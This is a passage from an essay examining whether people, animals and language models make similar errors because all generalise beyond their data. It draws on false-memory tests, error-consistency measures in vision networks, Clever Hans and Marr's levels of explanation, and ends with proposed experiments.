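1. People, animals and language models all draw conclusions that go beyond a finite set of data.
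2. They all make similar errors.
3. The best explanation for the similar errors is that all these learners go beyond their data.

They conclude that induction causes the errors. This argument is itself inductive, because its first two statements could be true even if the errors had separate causes.

Bowen Xu extends the comparison to perception. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to lie in a shadow. Xu argues that such illusions result from the way the mind normally works, and that hallucinations follow from the principles that allow language models to generalise. But he accepts that some of the models' errors seem arbitrary or absurd to people, and attributes this to how the models represent knowledge. This explanation suggests that induction alone doesn't determine what the errors look like.

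### Whether induction is a single process

Marie Curie could extract only tiny amounts of radium chloride, yet after seeing a few crystals she described the crystal form of radium chloride in general. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton asks why this inference was good. The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" cannot explain it, because that rule would also have let Curie conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. The rule also fails for common salt. A chemist who sees one perfectly cubic salt crystal will conclude that all salt crystals belong to the cubic system, a family of shapes that also includes octahedra, but not that they are all perfect cubes.

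Norton answers that Curie relied on facts about chemistry. Chemists knew that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, and that radium closely resembles barium, whose chloride has crystals of the same form. These facts support inferences about crystals but not about birthdays or verbs. Norton therefore holds that "all induction is local", and that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones.

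If he is right, "induction" may be too broad a term for a single cause. People who arrive late have usually been travelling, but that does not explain why one person's train broke down and another person took a wrong turn.

However, Norton is writing about which conclusions the evidence supports, and he expressly sets aside the psychological question of how people move from one belief to another. A brain might use the same mechanism for all its inferences even if different facts justify them. His theory therefore casts doubt on the first premise without refuting it.

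Psychology gives a more direct reason to doubt a common cause. Ilievski and colleagues describe three processes of generalisation: forming a rule from examples, extending a known rule to new situations, and adapting a rule to a different context by analogy. They also note that people often reason about causes, while statistical programs typically rely on correlations. The first premise is clearly true if it means only that all these learners go beyond their data, but it is much less certain that they all do so in the same way.

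### Word lists and recombined facts

If the second premise is right, people and models should make similar mistakes on the same task. Two teams have tested this with the word-list test, in which people who study words such as "bed" and "rest" falsely remember "sleep". When asked only whether a word was on the list, people accept the missing word about 70 per cent of the time. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six openly available models the test with 12 lists. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a version with eight lists.

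| Model | Accepted the missing word | Accepted other words that were not on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 0% |

Some of the smaller models made the same mistake as people, but much less often. Qwen2-7B accepted unrelated words as often as the missing theme words, so the theme of the lists does not explain its errors. The larger open models made almost no mistakes. Cao and colleagues consider GPT-4.1's result consistent with human false memory, but two other models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every missing word.

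The test is not really the same task for a model, because the model still has the list in its input, while a person has to remember it. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the larger models do well because they encode the words more reliably than human short-term memory does. The results therefore do not show how a model would behave if it had to rely on an incomplete trace of something from its training.

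Models make more errors when the list is long and its items overlap. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 980 pairings of invented objects and places, then asked whether certain pairings had been on the list. Some of the test pairings combined an object and a place that had both appeared, but not together. The model wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of these recombinations when each object and place had appeared in only one pairing, and 52.5 per cent when each had appeared in 20. It recognised 97.0 per cent of the real pairings in the first case and 98.8 per cent in the second.

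The model's errors resemble those of people who falsely recognise "insult" after studying "inside" and "consult", and of bumblebees that choose an object combining the features of two earlier ones. People's memory also becomes less accurate as the number of associations with each item grows. But the model's input contained the full list, which was enough to answer every question. The model failed to use evidence it had, whereas a person may have forgotten it. The model's mistakes are therefore not inductive errors under the narrower definition.

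Other features of human memory did not appear. People usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. GPT-4.1 recognised every word on the 12-word lists, so this test could not show whether the human pattern would emerge on a harder one.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found a closer resemblance in everyday reasoning. People and language models tended to get the same questions wrong, and their answers were similar even on pairs of questions that differed by a single word. In one question about soup, the right answer was that it gets "colder", but neither people nor models concluded this. Different models also made many of the same errors, which random guessing would not explain. Among tasks that people and models did in much the same form, this one gives the best support for the second premise. However, the researchers had to consider whether some human participants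 had used language models to answer, which would itself make the two sets of errors match.

### Whether people and networks misjudge the same pictures

Two students can both score 80 per cent without missing any of the same questions. To find out whether their errors coincide, one has to compare their answers question by question and allow for the overlap expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to do this in *Beyond accuracy*.

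Suppose a person and a neural network each name 80 per cent of a set of pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. They will therefore agree on 68 per cent by chance, where agreeing means being both right or both wrong. For any two accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>,

expected agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

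Error consistency, κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the person and the network agree on 74 per cent of the pictures, κ is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19.

| Out of 100 pictures | Unrelated errors | 74 per cent agreement | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 67 | 80 |
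| Both wrong | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Only one right | 32 | 26 | 0 |
| κ | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate learners, as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. We would expect a κ of 0.19 if the network copied the person's success or failure on 19 per cent of the pictures.

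Geirhos and colleagues compared people's errors with those of networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the networks, CORnet-S, had a design inspired by the primate visual system. The human data came from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. In one test, 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

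| Learners compared | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People's errors matched other people's four to five times as closely as they matched the networks'. CORnet-S has a brain-like design, but this did not make its errors more like people's. It made many of the same errors as ResNet-50, an ordinary network.

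Part of the gap between people and networks may come from their different accuracies. In another of these tests, on silhouettes, people averaged 75 per cent and networks 54 per cent. Even if people had been right on every silhouette that the networks got right, the two would have agreed on at most 79 per cent. Chance agreement would be 52 per cent, so κ could be at most 0.27/0.48, or about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least some of the low values that Geirhos and colleagues reported to such differences. Using data from monkeys' brains, it found a κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.23 between networks. On this evidence, networks are still less like monkeys than monkeys are like one another, but the gap is much smaller.

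Newer comparisons with people have also produced higher values. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values from 0.15 to 0.45 for a range of vision models. The pictures were different, so these figures don't prove that networks have become more humanlike since 2020. Only one person saw each picture, so there is no κ between people for comparison.

Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 pictures, the range of plausible values for κ can be about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 models, they confirmed that people agree more with one another than models do with people. But many of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance, so rankings of which model is most human-like are unreliable.

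κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a car, the two count as agreeing. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) proposes a stricter score for multiple-choice tests. It divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. If 20 per cent of students chose the model's answer and 30 per cent chose the most popular one, the score is 0.67.

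*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on distorted pictures, grouped by how difficult people found them. Some moderate distortions created misleading cues that drew many people to the same wrong answer, and some of these cues misled the networks too. On harder pictures that were blurred or noisy, agreement between people and convolutional networks, an older type of image network, fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and language made the errors most like people's overall, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

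The second premise is therefore partly true of vision. People and networks share more errors than they would by chance, but far fewer than people share with one another. Even the shared errors may reveal little about how people and networks see. Two students who think in quite different ways may give the same wrong answer to an exam question if a misprint makes it misleading. Similarly, a picture of a cat blurred until it looks like a dog may mislead any learner that can recognise dogs.

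Low values do not rule out a common cause either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two systems must make similar errors before we can conclude that they use a similar strategy. But two children could form past tenses in the same way and still make different errors, because one has often heard "went" and the other has often heard "broke". The people and networks in these experiments had learned from very different experiences, so some of their errors would differ even if they generalised in the same way.

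### One answer, two explanations

In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him to add three and two, he tapped his hoof five times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. The horse was responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

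A child who can add would also have tapped five times, so the answer alone could not show how Hans had reached it. The same is true of errors. If a questioner wrongly believed that seven and six make fourteen, Hans might well have tapped fourteen times. A child who was bad at sums might have done the same for a different reason. Pfungst could tell the explanations apart only by changing the conditions.

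Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that follow different steps but always produce the same result. Similar errors are therefore not enough to show a similar method, and the third premise needs further evidence. The debate over whether children say "goed" because of a rule or a network of associations shows how hard that evidence can be to find, even for one error in one species.

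Marcus thinks the third premise is wrong. People say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or have a mental disorder, whereas language models have no intentions, egos or financial interests. He thinks a model produces all its statements, true or false, by the same statistical reconstruction of likely words, without distinguishing truth from falsehood or checking facts.

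His list shows that people have causes of error that models lack. But this does not refute the narrower claim about overgeneralisation and false memory. His list includes misremembering, and people seem to produce true and false memories in much the same way when they reconstruct a list of words. The shared source of true and false statements is therefore as much a similarity between people and models as a difference. Marcus's point about fact-checking is also out of date, since models can now search for sources and work through an answer before giving it. Some have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, although these sometimes fail.

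His objection is stronger for particular mechanisms, since people do not receive text in the chunks that a model does, and models have no dopamine. In a 2026 psychiatric comparison, De Boer and colleagues similarly found that models and patients can behave alike although the mechanisms differ. Human hallucinations do not all have the same mechanism either, so a resemblance to them would not identify a single cause.

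### Errors that models may have learned from people

Language models can also make human errors because they learn from what people write. Hans could give a wrong answer because his questioner believed it, and a model can repeat a misconception because its training text contains it. The similar errors would then have a common cause, but that cause would be human error rather than induction.

Supporters of the comparison sometimes offer this explanation themselves. Diario UNO's *Por qué la inteligencia artificial "alucina" datos*, a news report on a talk by Hinton, says that models fill gaps because they learn from vast amounts of human text. If so, their behaviour is not independent evidence that every learner must fill gaps this way.

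Errors in reasoning are a harder case. People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, even when they should consider only whether it follows. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but has a false premise, and people may reject it because they don't believe the conclusion. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research showing that an argument's content also influences language models. A model could have learned this habit from human arguments, or developed it independently because sensible text contains more true conclusions than false ones, which makes believability a useful clue.

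But models do not reproduce every human weakness. The same paper describes how ten language models, despite being trained on human text, consistently underestimated how hard people find the 1,031 questions in a Brazilian national exam.

Copying human mistakes cannot explain all overgeneralisation, because models with no such mistakes in their training data also overgeneralise. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random sequences, and common patterns still displaced rarer ones. Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned from correct past tenses but still produced wrong ones. Copying is a more serious confound when someone argues from a specifically human error, such as answering "two" to the Moses question. Text about this famous trick question could have taught a model either the mistake or the correct answer.

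### A common problem with different mechanisms

The best reply to these objections is to give up the search for a common mechanism. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. Adding 47 and 38 illustrates them.

| Level | What it explains | A person with a pencil | A calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem and what counts as solving it | Find the sum | Find the sum |
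| Algorithmic | The steps that lead to an answer | Add the units, carry the one, add the tens | Add the numbers in binary |
| Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Brain, hand and pencil | Electronic circuits |

Some errors have an explanation at the computational level. One third cannot be written exactly with a finite number of decimal digits, so a person and a calculator limited to four decimal places must both write something slightly wrong, such as 0.3333, although they have no working parts in common. By contrast, if the person forgets to carry the one when adding, the nature of addition does not explain the error, and we have to look at the steps the person followed.

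A supporter of the common-cause claim can compare induction to writing one third as a decimal, where any finite number of digits leaves an error, whoever writes them. The four cards don't determine the fifth, whether the learner is a child, a pigeon or a neural network. On this view, the shared cause of their errors is the problem itself, whatever mechanism each learner uses.

Shepard's law is the best example of an explanation at this level, because it depends on the problem of judging how far a category extends rather than on how bees or people solve it. This answers Marcus's objection, since the argument doesn't require the learners to have similar parts. It also partly answers the objection from Norton's theory, because even if each induction relies on different facts, the available facts may still be consistent with more than one conclusion.

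By itself, the reply predicts only that learners will make errors when the evidence leaves a question open and they answer anyway, not which errors they will make or how often. To predict that rats would blame an illness on the flavour of their water, for example, one has to know about their inductive bias. Shepard's law also needs additional assumptions about which categories are likely and how learners perceive differences.

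The shared problem also does not show how to reduce an error. A model may invent a paper's title because its training rewarded guessing or because it recognised the author's name, and these causes call for different remedies. A teacher who wants a child to stop saying "goed" needs other information, such as whether the child already knows "went".

The reply also excludes some errors that look similar. It covers a guess about an unseen card, but not the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" or the recombined pairings that GPT-4.1 accepted with the full list in its input, because in those cases the evidence determined the answer. One could widen the problem to include limited memory and computing time, which all real learners share. But the common cause would then include limited resources as well as induction, and almost any mistake could be attributed to it.

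### Experiments that could tell the causes apart

Researchers could begin by teaching people, animals and several kinds of network to sort invented objects using the same examples, then giving them all the same new objects to sort. The objects would have to be unfamiliar to all the learners, and all of them would have to be able to perceive the examples. The rewards should also match, including the reward for declining to answer, so that researchers do not mistake a difference in willingness to guess for a difference in generalisation.

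The experiment should vary architecture and data separately. If different architectures make the same errors after the same examples, the data or the problem probably explains more of those errors than the architecture does. If the errors differ, the learners' inductive biases must differ. Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest the first outcome, because networks with quite different structures agreed closely after training on the same photographs. One pair reached a κ of 0.793, although one network had 121 layers and the other 18. But these were all convolutional networks with similar training goals, so the comparison does not show what would happen with a pigeon or a person.

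Experimenters could also supply the missing evidence. Suppose the learners have seen four cards and wrongly put the fifth in the yes pile. The experimenters could show them where it belongs and test them on it again later. A learner that made the mistake only because the evidence left the answer open should now get it right. If it repeats the mistake, the cause may be poor memory, a failure to use what it knows, or an inability to represent the difference. Two learners that made the same error at first could differ on the later test.

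Training models without human text would test whether they copy human errors. A model could learn from video and sound recorded in places without people, or from a simulated world whose facts the researchers control. If it still combined parts of different events into false memories, it could not have learned this from human accounts. Researchers could also train two identical language models, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with a particular human mistake and all discussion of it removed. Any difference in how often the models made that mistake would measure the effect of copying.

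Existing vision models allow a weak version of this test. In the comparison by Binxia Xu and colleagues, models that had learned from language as well as pictures made the errors most like people's, and the researchers suggest that knowledge of language may have guided these models towards human answers. We would expect this result if learning from human text makes models' errors more like people's. But these models also differed from the others in their training data and methods, so language may not be the reason.

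Finally, researchers could change one suspected cause and compare how errors change across learners. Playing a tone more often made mice more likely to report it when it was absent. Researchers could give people and networks the same task, make the tone more common by the same amount, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much their false reports should increase. If false reports increased by about the predicted amount in all three, that would be good evidence that they were dealing with the same problem in a similar way. To find out whether they also used the same steps, researchers would still have to interfere with those steps directly, as they did when they raised dopamine in the mice.
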